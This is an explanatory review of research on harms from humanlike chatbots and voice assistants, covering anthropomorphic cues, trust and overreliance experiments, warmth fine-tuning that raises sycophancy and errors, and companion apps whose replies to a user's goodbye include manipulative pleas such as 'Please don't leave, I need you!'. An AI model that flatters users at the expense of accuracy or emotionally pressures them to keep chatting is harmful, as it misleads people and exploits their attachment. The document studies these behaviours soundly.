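# Harms from Humanlike AI Assistants and Dialogue Systems

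## What makes a dialogue system seem human

Dialogue systems are computer programs that converse with people in text or speech. They include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies offer mainly as friends, partners or confidants. Most recent systems run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word by training on vast amounts of human writing. Their output reads much like a person's, and users often credit them with feelings, intentions or understanding. Attributing human characteristics to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism.

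Two papers explain in detail why this might harm users. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) argued against "gratuitous anthropomorphic features" in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, a position paper presented at EMNLP, a language technology conference. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), writing from Google DeepMind, which builds these systems, mapped the risks to users and society in *All Too Human?*. They accepted that the effects are often benign, and concluded that developers have to judge case by case how much human-likeness is acceptable, and of what kind.

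The two papers are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected papers would be. Verena Rieser is an author of both, and had moved from Heriot-Watt University to Google DeepMind by the time *Mirages* appeared. Canfer Akbulut commented on a draft of *Mirages*, and the Google DeepMind paper builds on its list of humanlike features.

### Cues, attributions and whether the attributions are right

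A humanlike cue is a feature of a system's design or output, such as the words "I feel" or a human voice, that can prompt users to anthropomorphise the system, or attribute human qualities to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attribution from the deliberate design of cues, which it calls "anthropomimesis". *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026), which covers 22 studies, found that writing on the ethics of chatbots also usually centres its definition of anthropomorphism on attribution. Separating design from attribution matters in practice because users can anthropomorphise a program whose designer included no cues on purpose, and can ignore cues that a designer worked hard on.

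Freire and colleagues argue that whether a system has the human capacities people attribute to it must be judged separately for each capacity. A chatbot that outputs "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band" may well have stored that fact. The output "I haven't eaten or slept since yesterday" is misleading because no chatbot eats or sleeps. Even the accurate sentence can lead the user to an unsupported belief, such as that the system cares about their taste in music. Checking whether a system's sentences are true therefore won't catch every misleading cue.

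Both papers assume that present systems have no feelings. Much of their argument would hold even if this were false, since a system with feelings could still give bad medical advice.

### Why people anthropomorphise machines

Evidence that people treat computers socially predates modern chatbots. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply to them the rules they use with one another. In the group's best-known experiment, a computer tutored participants, tested them, and then praised its own performance. A third of the participants rated the computer on the same machine, a third on a machine across the room, and a third on paper. Those who used the same machine gave it higher ratings, much as people do when a teacher asks them in person how a lesson went. The researchers had picked experienced computer users, who would find politeness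 to a computer absurd, and those users insisted that they had not been polite.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study directly and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. The 2026 paper *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will carry over to chatbots, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers. This prediction is reasonable, but still a guess. If the effect wore off for desktop computers because people became familiar with them, it may eventually wear off for chatbots too, which complicates forecasts of long-term harm.

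Both papers take their psychology from Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who in 2007 traced anthropomorphism to three factors. The first is accessible knowledge. People know what it is like to be human far better than they know how anything else works, so they start from that knowledge and correct it as they learn more about the object, which may be why children anthropomorphise most. The second is the need to predict, since a program's behaviour feels less uncertain if the program seems to have intentions. The third is the need for company. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made people more aware of their own loneliness, and those people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human.

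People can respond this way while knowing that they are using a computer, as Nass's participants did. Abercrombie and colleagues describe the process as mostly "mindless", an automatic response to cues in the interface rather than a considered opinion that the machine has a mind. Freire and colleagues compare it to pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in a cloud even when you know that it has none. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the same experience with text, where coherence, self-reference and emotional wording give the impression of a mind. The older term is the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum whose users read understanding into superficial replies.

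This analogy supports only a limited conclusion. Freire and colleagues write only that knowing "may be insufficient" to prevent the response, and Epley's account allows that knowledge can correct a first impression. A user who knows they are talking to a machine may still respond socially, but that doesn't mean the knowledge makes no difference.

### The catalogues of cues

Epley's theory covers what leads a person to anthropomorphize, but not which properties of a machine trigger it. Abercrombie and colleagues compiled their catalogue to fill that gap, sorting linguistic cues into four groups.

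- **Voice.** Listeners infer age, personality and emotion from a voice alone. Google's Duplex, a system for making phone calls, produced hesitations such as "um" and "uh", and people who heard it believed they were talking to a human.
- **Content.** This is the largest group and covers what the output is about: opinions, empathy, acceptance of blame, the word "I". A clear case is output that describes crying, eating or having a family.
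- **Register and style.** Pleasantries are the simplest example, since they maintain a social relation and carry no information.
- **Roles.** A system that answers a medical question with a diagnosis and a treatment plan occupies an expert's role without the qualifications. (Most assistants occupy a secretary's role instead, which the authors connect with gender stereotypes.)

Some of these cues are useful. A phrase such as "I'm not sure but..." sounds human, and it can also warn the user that an answer is unreliable. Spoken hesitations work the same way, because listeners tend to place less confidence in a hesitant reply. A designer who removed every humanlike cue would also remove some honest signals of doubt.

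Abercrombie and colleagues think that cues make a system humanlike in combination rather than singly, and compare them to marks on a canvas that together form a portrait. They place systems on a spectrum of human-likeness, with no threshold at which a system becomes humanlike. Systems at the low end are interactive, use language and fill a role that a human could fill. Every dialogue system has at least these features, so removing other cues can reduce its human-likeness but cannot eliminate it.

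Akbulut and colleagues list 19 features, drawing on social robots, voice assistants and the earlier taxonomy. The features fall fairly naturally into three groups.

| What the cue concerns | Features listed by Akbulut and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Personal pronouns; personal history; internal states; claims of humanness; preferences and opinions; needs and desires; physical activities; human identity or group membership | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger" |
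| The user | Feelings towards the user; a relationship status; similarity to the user; memory of user-specific information; emotional or physical dependence on the user | "I feel lonely when you're not around" |
| Outward appearance | Humanlike avatar, face, voice, movement and name; an appearance that implies an identity group | Replika's customisable avatars |

The middle row is the main addition. Most of the content cues in *Mirages* concern what the machine supposedly is, while "You're my best friend" concerns what the user and the machine are to each other. A system that says it is lonely goes further, because it gives the user something to feel responsible for. Such cues about the relationship matter most for attachment. The list collects features that people have linked with human-likeness but does not rank them. It comes with a warning that cues differ in strength and that many anthropomorphic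 impressions lead to no harm.

For *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 cases from real conversations, using 50 sources that included news articles, research papers and social media posts. They identified 19 types of expression, the same number as Google DeepMind, but the two lists differ. The cases include a Replika message reading "You can't ignore me forever!" and one from Microsoft's Bing Chat reading "Please don't hate me." They chose cases that someone had already described as humanlike or harmful, and kept collecting until they found no new types. The taxonomy therefore shows the variety of such language well, but not how common it is.

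### Cues by design and cues from training

Some humanlike cues are deliberate design choices, such as a name, a human voice, a face, or a "typing" icon like those in messaging apps. Others arise without anyone choosing them. A language model imitates its training text, as Akbulut and colleagues explain. People wrote most of that text, and it includes first-hand accounts of what they felt, did and lived through. Later training that aims at other qualities, such as helpfulness, can make the model's behaviour more humanlike as a side effect.

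For *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) sampled about 900 two-turn exchanges from nine data sources, of which seven were collections of human writing and only two contained chatbot output. They asked online crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give each reply. "That movie made me cry" is the sort of reply it could not. Abercrombie and colleagues describe these sources as nine systems and report that raters found 20–30% of their utterances impossible for a machine. Akbulut and colleagues, citing the same study, put the figure at a fifth of all dialogues in common training sources.

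The rejection rate averaged about a fifth across the nine sources, not all of which were dialogue systems, but it ranged from almost zero to around half. Raters accepted practically every reply from dialogues about tasks such as restaurant bookings. They rejected about 20% of replies from Reddit, about 30% from small talk between crowdworkers, and around half of the sentences that crowdworkers had written as personas for chatbot training. They rejected about a third of replies from Blender, a chatbot whose training data resembled a blend of several such sources.

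That range matters for the distinction between chosen and inherited cues, because a developer who trains on persona sentences rather than booking dialogues is choosing how human the system will seem, even if they don't think of it that way. The study also measured something narrower than anthropomorphism, because a reply like "I understand" might pass as something a machine can truthfully output and still make the system seem human.

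Abercrombie and colleagues use an invented question, "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?", to show how a chatbot can sound human even while denying human traits. The chatbot's reply begins "As an AI language model" and denies having a physical form, experiences or emotions. But it is written in the first person: it uses the word "I" three times, refers to "my skin" while denying that it has a body, and closes by saying "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation.

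The paper then de-anthropomorphises the reply, which means removing or reducing its humanlike cues. In the new version, "Generative language models" have no physical form, "my skin" becomes "a person's skin", and a statement about what the data behind the model suggests replaces "I understand". The factual content hardly changes, but the first-person speaker is gone and the user learns where the claim about sunshine comes from. The comparison shows that a sentence can deny having feelings and still sound humanlike. However, the rewrite is the paper's own, and the paper does not test whether readers respond to it differently.

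### Measuring the behaviour over several turns

Single replies like this one may miss much of what users meet, because conversations develop. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a test called AnthroBench to measure humanlike output across a conversation. Rieser and Weidinger are also among its authors. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories:

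- **personhood claims:** sentience, personal history, personal relationships and first-person pronouns;
- **internal states:** desires, emotions and agency;
- **physical embodiment:** having a body, moving, and sensing;
- **relationship-building:** empathy, validation of the user's feelings or opinions, relatability, and explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user.

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot liked to do as a child, and adapted each to eight scenarios, from planning a trip to coping with burnout, for a total of 960 openings. A language model then played the user in five-turn conversations, which produced 4,800 replies from each system tested. Three other models checked each reply for each behaviour, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present if at least two models found it. For pronouns, they used a simple count. The three models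 agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the test on four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most common kind of humanlike behaviour, and only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Humanlike behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The researchers suspect that common training methods suppress claims to have a family or a childhood while encouraging a friendly manner. If so, developers had largely suppressed the crudest cues in the catalogues, but the relational ones remained.

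For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a one-question test would have missed those instances. Humanlike behaviour in one reply also made further humanlike behaviour more likely in the next. Some of this repetition may come from repeated asking, because the simulated user was instructed to stay focused on its opening question.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,101 participants to test whether the behaviours they had counted affect people. Each participant talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to behave in humanlike ways often and the other rarely. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants gave the first version an average of 4 and the second 3.25. When participants described the system in writing, the typical description of the first version was about four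 times as likely to frame it as human as to frame it as non-human, compared with three times for the second.

This is good evidence that these cues change how people see a system. The study tested the cues together, so it cannot show which ones had an effect. The version with few cues still scored above the midpoint of the scale, which fits the view that any system able to converse starts out fairly humanlike. The frequencies are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old. They also come from short English conversations whose openings the researchers designed to provoke humanlike replies, so they are not rates for everyday use.

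### The argument in four steps

Neither Abercrombie and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues set out their case as a list of premises. Reconstructed from both papers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanlike cues cause users to attribute human characteristics to a system.
2. That attribution raises users' trust in the system, or their emotional attachment to it.
3. Trust and attachment cause harm when they are misplaced or when somebody exploits them.
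4. Changing the cues, or the conditions in which people use the system, reduces the harm.

In this report, misplaced trust means trust that exceeds what a system's real abilities or interests justify. This attitude may lead to overreliance, the behaviour of accepting or acting on wrong or unsuitable output. Emotional attachment is a bond that a user feels with a system, and it may become dependence. Manipulation, which is influencing people through their emotions or weaknesses instead of giving them reasons, can exploit either misplaced trust or attachment.

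The reconstruction leans towards *All Too Human?*, which names trust and attachment as the two mechanisms most likely to enable harm in the near term. It also matches the wider literature fairly well. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found a similar chain from attributions of expertise, care or a social role to outcomes such as overreliance and dependency. Only six of the studies reported empirical work, so researchers have mostly argued for these links without testing them.

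Any one of these steps could be false even if the others are true. AnthroBench supports step 1, but a user might find a chatbot more humanlike without trusting it more. Users might also come to trust a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with anthropomorphism, such as fluent or usually correct answers, and then removing the word "I" would not reduce overreliance. Designers most need step 4, which does not follow from the other three. A harm can persist after a cue that contributed to it is removed, and removing the cue may take away something users valued.

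## Misplaced trust and overreliance

Researchers can observe overreliance directly but not misplaced trust, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Suppose two people ask a chatbot about chest pain that started after they moved some furniture, and it confidently tells both that they have strained a muscle and should rest. The first person has strained a muscle, but the second is having a heart attack. Both trusted the chatbot and relied on it, but only the second overrelied, because only the second person's answer was wrong. Whether their trust was misplaced depends on how well the chatbot can distinguish the two conditions, which neither person can judge from a single answer. If it can't distinguish them, both people's trust was misplaced, even though the first person's answer happened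 to be right. People can also make the opposite mistake, underreliance, by rejecting a correct answer.

Abercrombie and colleagues warn that encouraging people to relate to a system as if it were human can lead to dangerous overreliance. In the worst case, a person follows the system's advice or instructions and does harm. Akbulut and colleagues object when developers encourage trust based on how close a user feels to the assistant. They accept trust that matches a system's true ability, which the makers of robots and self-driving cars also try to earn. Closeness is a poor guide to ability, since a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to can still give bad medical advice. They expect the most serious consequences when people confide in a chatbot during a mental health crisis, or ask it for medical, legal or financial advice.

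The two kinds of trust are hard to separate in practice. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which a realistic voice raised emotional trust in voice assistants. In other work they cite, people judged assistants with humanlike fluency to be more intelligent and competent, and were more willing to give them tasks. So a cue unrelated to ability may raise a user's estimate of it.

### Do humanlike cues raise trust?

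If steps 1 and 2 of the argument hold, adding humanlike cues to a chatbot should make people see it as more human and trust it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,500 people in ten countries.

In the first of two studies, 1,100 people chatted in their own language for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious when asked about consciousness in a questionnaire. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made it feel human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (about a third), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (a quarter) and how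 fast it replied (slightly under a quarter).

The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. It varied two things independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

- **Presentation.** The humanlike setting had a name, a human emoji, informal wording, and replies of uneven speed and length. The machine-like setting had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
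- **Sociability.** The sociable setting was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. The other kept to the facts and the task.

A game played for real money measured participants' trust in the chatbot. Each participant received 100 points, which converted into a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The game tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than they had sent, so the game measured trust through their behavior, in addition to what they reported.

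The most humanlike version scored 0.386 points higher than the plainest one on a five-point scale of human-likeness. People also engaged with it more, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), but sent it practically the same number of points (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either. Based on their data, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this is likely because the humanlike versions did not seem any more competent or intelligent.

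This is good evidence that humanlike design does not always raise trust, but it covers only a narrow range of situations. The chats were short, typed and harmless. All four versions ran on the same model, which is sociable by default, so the contrast between them was mild. The game is also an odd stand-in for taking medical advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points, so the amount sent mostly reflects how generous participants expected it to be, not whether they would believe what it told them about chest pain.

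The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust and the wish to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but a factual manner lowered both. Even step 1 looks uneven across countries, since the most humanlike version seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. But with only about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects at least about twice the size conventionally considered small, and the researchers treat the country results as exploratory. The contrast between Brazil and Japan needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

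*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) also found that competence mattered most for trust. The 115 participants, mostly young adults, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot whose instructions kept changing. For 58 of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to minimal, medium or maximal. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence made no significant difference to them. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust ratings by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for the same change in warmth.

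Warmth raised trust here, unlike in the ten-country experiment. The two results may be compatible, because nearly all of the gain came between minimal and medium warmth. Going from medium to maximal warmth did not significantly increase either trust or human-likeness. A chatbot told to show almost no warmth may seem cold, which few commercial assistants do. If trust levels off at moderate warmth, making a friendly assistant friendlier would add little trust.

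The chatbots for the other 57 participants varied in empathy. Output that showed an understanding of the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more humanlike and increased trust in it. Output that seemed to share those feelings also made the chatbot seem more humanlike but did not increase trust, so step 1 held for this cue but step 2 did not hold for trust.

Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings, which are a weak guide to overreliance because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, people may not notice their own overreliance. Researchers also need to record what people do. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people which mental capacities a language model has, then recorded whether they revised their decisions after seeing a model's advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model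 followed its advice more. Those who attributed more experience to it, meaning capacities such as feeling emotions, followed its advice less, and belief in its consciousness was not associated with following more advice.

The study was correlational, so it can't show that changing a belief would change how people use advice. It does suggest that knowing whether someone sees a chatbot as human isn't enough to predict their trust in it. Users who think it is clever and users who think it has feelings are both anthropomorphising it, but they seem to treat its advice in opposite ways.

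### Names, faces and a friendly tone

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. They varied the adviser's name ("David" or a bot code), picture (a photo of a person or an image of a computer) and communication style. Style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, the photo had a small effect, and the name had none. None of these cues significantly changed people's trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill.

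Yet people who found the adviser more humanlike, for whatever reason, did trust it more in both ways. Reani and colleagues interpret this to mean that perceived human-likeness raises trust, and that trust in competence then makes the recommended investment seem less risky. But perceived human-likeness and trust were only correlated. Someone who likes chatbots in general might rate the adviser highly on both, even if neither causes the other.

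The failure to detect an effect of the cues on trust is not strong evidence against the causal chain either. The most humanlike version was rated only 0.57 points more humanlike than the most machine-like one on a seven-point scale. Even if the correlation between perceived humanlikeness and trust were entirely causal, a difference of that size would raise trust in the adviser's competence by about an eighth of a point, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. The experiment also relied entirely on ratings, and participants risked no money.

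*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on overreliance. Each of its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. The researchers made three of the chatbot's answers right and three wrong. About half of the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly sign-off. All participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

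When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer. It did not significantly change how often people checked, or how often they got the question right. These findings are compatible because each question had four options, and some people in the neutral group rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but chose another wrong one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people towards agreement without their noticing. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The effect was of similar size whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but it just missed statistical significance when the chatbot was right and was also not significant across all answers combined. The data fit a general tendency to agree with a friendly chatbot as well as they fit a particular tendency to accept its errors.

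Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the chatbot's tone. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on every question and 63 never did. Those who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants reported this trust after the task, so the task may have affected it, but the split suggests that many people have a fixed habit of checking or not checking, whatever the chatbot's tone.

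### When warmth changes the answers

In all of these experiments the question was how people respond to a chatbot's manner. Warmth can also do harm by making the answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, showed this in five language models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. (Lujain Ibrahim also led the work on AnthroBench.)

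The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. The new replies had more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user, all familiar humanlike cues. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies, meaning they continued its training on this small, specialised set of examples. They compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

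The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but the averages in its results are lower. On plain questions, the average increase was 7.43 points overall and 8.6 points on medical questions. These increases are still large given the original models' error rates of 4% to 35%.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, because the warm models were more inclined to agree. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the paper gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that "it's fascinating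 how it can sometimes provide relief".

Fine-tuning sometimes damages a model whatever the new examples contain, so as a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the fine-tuning process itself is unlikely to explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

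Warmth can cause harm in this way even if users' trust doesn't rise. Suppose that users accept 80 of every 100 answers without checking, whatever the chatbot's tone. If the original model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, they accept about 8 errors. If the warm version gets 17 wrong, they accept about 14. Their trust is the same, but more of it is misplaced because the warm version is less reliable. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives no reason to think that users would compensate by checking a warm chatbot more often. The harm also doesn't depend on users seeing anything human in the chatbot, since someone who regards it as a mere text generator gets the same wrong answer about heart attacks.

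It is unclear how much of this happens in commercial products. The models date from 2024, and large developers may train their models more carefully, rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than fine-tuning it to be warm. People may also rarely express sadness and ask a factual question in the same message. Ibrahim and colleagues tested what the models wrote but did not study how people used it.

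### Overreliance on plain chatbots

People also overrely on AI that has no added humanlike cues. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. They secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right, but did not vary how human it seemed. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

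Liu and colleagues found similar behaviour in longer tasks. They planted plausible errors in the output of a chatbot that 77 people used to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The participants who let most of the errors through tended to skip the task instructions and copy and paste a lot. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it. Most of this looks like saving effort, and if so, removing a chatbot's name or emojis would do little to stop it.

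Human-likeness may still matter, because even a plain chatbot converses, and conversation is itself a humanlike cue. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting its inaccuracies, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. Optional cues such as emojis may add little because the conversational format already accounts for most of the effect on trust. Comparing two chatbots can't test this, because both converse. Researchers would have to give people identical answers in a conversation and in static text, and record how many errors they accept in each.

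### Trust in more capable models

What counts as misplaced trust changes as models improve. In 2023, Abercrombie and colleagues wrote that dialogue systems could not correctly recognise emotions. They also cited tests from 2021 in which most systems did not answer truthfully when asked if they were human. These statements are now out of date. Kadambi and colleagues cite more recent work in which chatbots sometimes outperformed physicians on empathy when answering patients' questions.

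Yazan and colleagues encountered this progress while designing their experiment. They had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, taken from a public archive, but found that current models could answer most of them, so they kept one and had to write the other five themselves. On most of the archived questions, trust that would have been misplaced in the earlier models is justified in the newer ones.

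People bring habits from everyday use into the laboratory, which affects how to interpret experiments with planted errors. In one such experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time by design, so believing it by default was unwarranted. The same habit might be sensible with a chatbot that is wrong only once in a hundred answers. Underreliance also becomes more harmful as models improve. In the same experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer when it was right.

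The problem persists even as models improve. In 2025, chatbots still gave wrong answers to questions where sources conflict or a detail of wording matters, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of elephants is more famous. A user who doesn't already know the answer is unlikely to notice such a mistake. People also have less reason to look for errors as they become rarer.

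Freire and colleagues add that better performance may strengthen mistaken attributions instead of justifying them. If a chatbot is usually right about medicine, users have good reason to trust its medical answers. They may also conclude that it understands them or cares what happens to them, but its accuracy is not evidence of either. Its accuracy is also not evidence of whose interests it serves, since a company can offer excellent medical answers and still design its chatbot to keep people talking for longer than is good for them.

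## Emotional attachment, manipulation and stereotypes

A user can become attached to a chatbot without overestimating its abilities. Someone may know that the chatbot gets facts wrong and still miss it when the app is down. Akbulut and colleagues treat this bond as a second route to harm because it gives the system, and the company behind it, influence over what the user thinks and feels.

Attachment to a chatbot differs from dependence on it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, accept that affection for a chatbot can be meaningful and harmless, but see a problem when turning to it for comfort becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or replaces the user's own judgement. They call this "emotional overreliance", but "dependence" is clearer, since a user can depend on a chatbot even if all its answers are correct.

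### From attachment to harm

Akbulut and colleagues list five harms that they consider already observed or likely soon. The most straightforward is loss of privacy. People tell a trusted chatbot things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative, and a sympathetic reply encourages them to reveal more. Abercrombie and colleagues add that people tend to reciprocate when a program discloses something about itself, even if the disclosure is obviously insincere. Anyone who confides in a chatbot also gives data to a company and may never get it back. A leak could expose them to harassment or blackmail.

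Attachment may also make people easier to influence. An attached user might adopt a companion chatbot's opinions or leave decisions to it. Akbulut and colleagues argue that this undermines the user's autonomy even if nobody intended it, and that anyone who wants to manipulate the user could exploit it. In a mental health crisis, an attached user may turn to the chatbot instead of a person who could help. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work which found that a small percentage of users disclose such crises to companion chatbots, and that the replies were often inadequate and some were potentially harmful.

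Users can also feel betrayed when a chatbot that seemed like a friend stops behaving like one. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, a user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and it replied by asking for the user's name. The user angrily demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once". Better models should make such lapses rarer. But they won't remove users' false sense of responsibility for a chatbot, and may worsen it, because users who believe a chatbot's expressed feelings are genuine can feel guilty for neglecting it and spend time on needs that don't exist. Akbulut and colleagues take this point from Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who analysed 582 posts about Replika in 2022.

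Akbulut and colleagues distinguish these five from three harms to society that might follow if humanlike AI became widespread. People might neglect one another for undemanding chatbots (degradation), drift apart in their beliefs because agreeable assistants confirm whatever each person thinks (disorientation), or end up unfulfilled by company that can't reciprocate (dissatisfaction). They call these risks hypothetical and write that such risks alone cannot guide AI development. Researchers have since begun to test whether individual users see less of other people or become surer that they are right, though even clear results would fall far short of showing that a whole society's ties had decayed.

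### Manipulation at the moment of goodbye

Reminding a user of their own goal, as in "You wanted to be asleep by eleven," is ordinary persuasion. A chatbot manipulates the user when it pleads, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas and colleagues used this plea in an experiment after finding similar ones in popular companion apps.

The researchers studied goodbyes because many users announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond. Across three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

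The researchers then collected 200 replies from each of six apps to a user saying goodbye. The user was GPT-4o, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads | Sold premium add-ons |
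|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and the average for all six is 31%. The paper also defined manipulation broadly. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a polite host might also say. Replies that implied the chatbot would suffer, or that described physically restraining the user, made up at most 13% of the five apps' replies.

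To test whether such messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. People who received a plain farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie instead replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, people sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The four other manipulative replies also delayed people, by roughly 25 to 50 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so they may not benefit the company.

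Flourish is also a conversational companion, so human-likeness alone doesn't explain the manipulative goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to purpose, because Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, whereas the other companies have a financial reason to keep users online. That is plausible, but one app isn't enough to establish it, and the other five don't clearly fit the explanation. Chai showed ads but had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika had no ads and more than twice Chai's rate.

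An audit of messages can't show what a company intended either. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. A character written as a possessive lover may produce possessive goodbyes that nobody at the company planned, although the company could still have prevented them.

Human-likeness may explain why people say goodbye to a chatbot at all, which creates the chance to manipulate them as they leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative message. In 43% the participant replied politely, and in 75% they repeated that they were leaving, much as they might with a clingy friend. But the most effective message worked by arousing curiosity, as a teasing headline does. Every participant talked to the same humanlike chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much its human-likeness contributed.

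### Evidence from people who use companion chatbots

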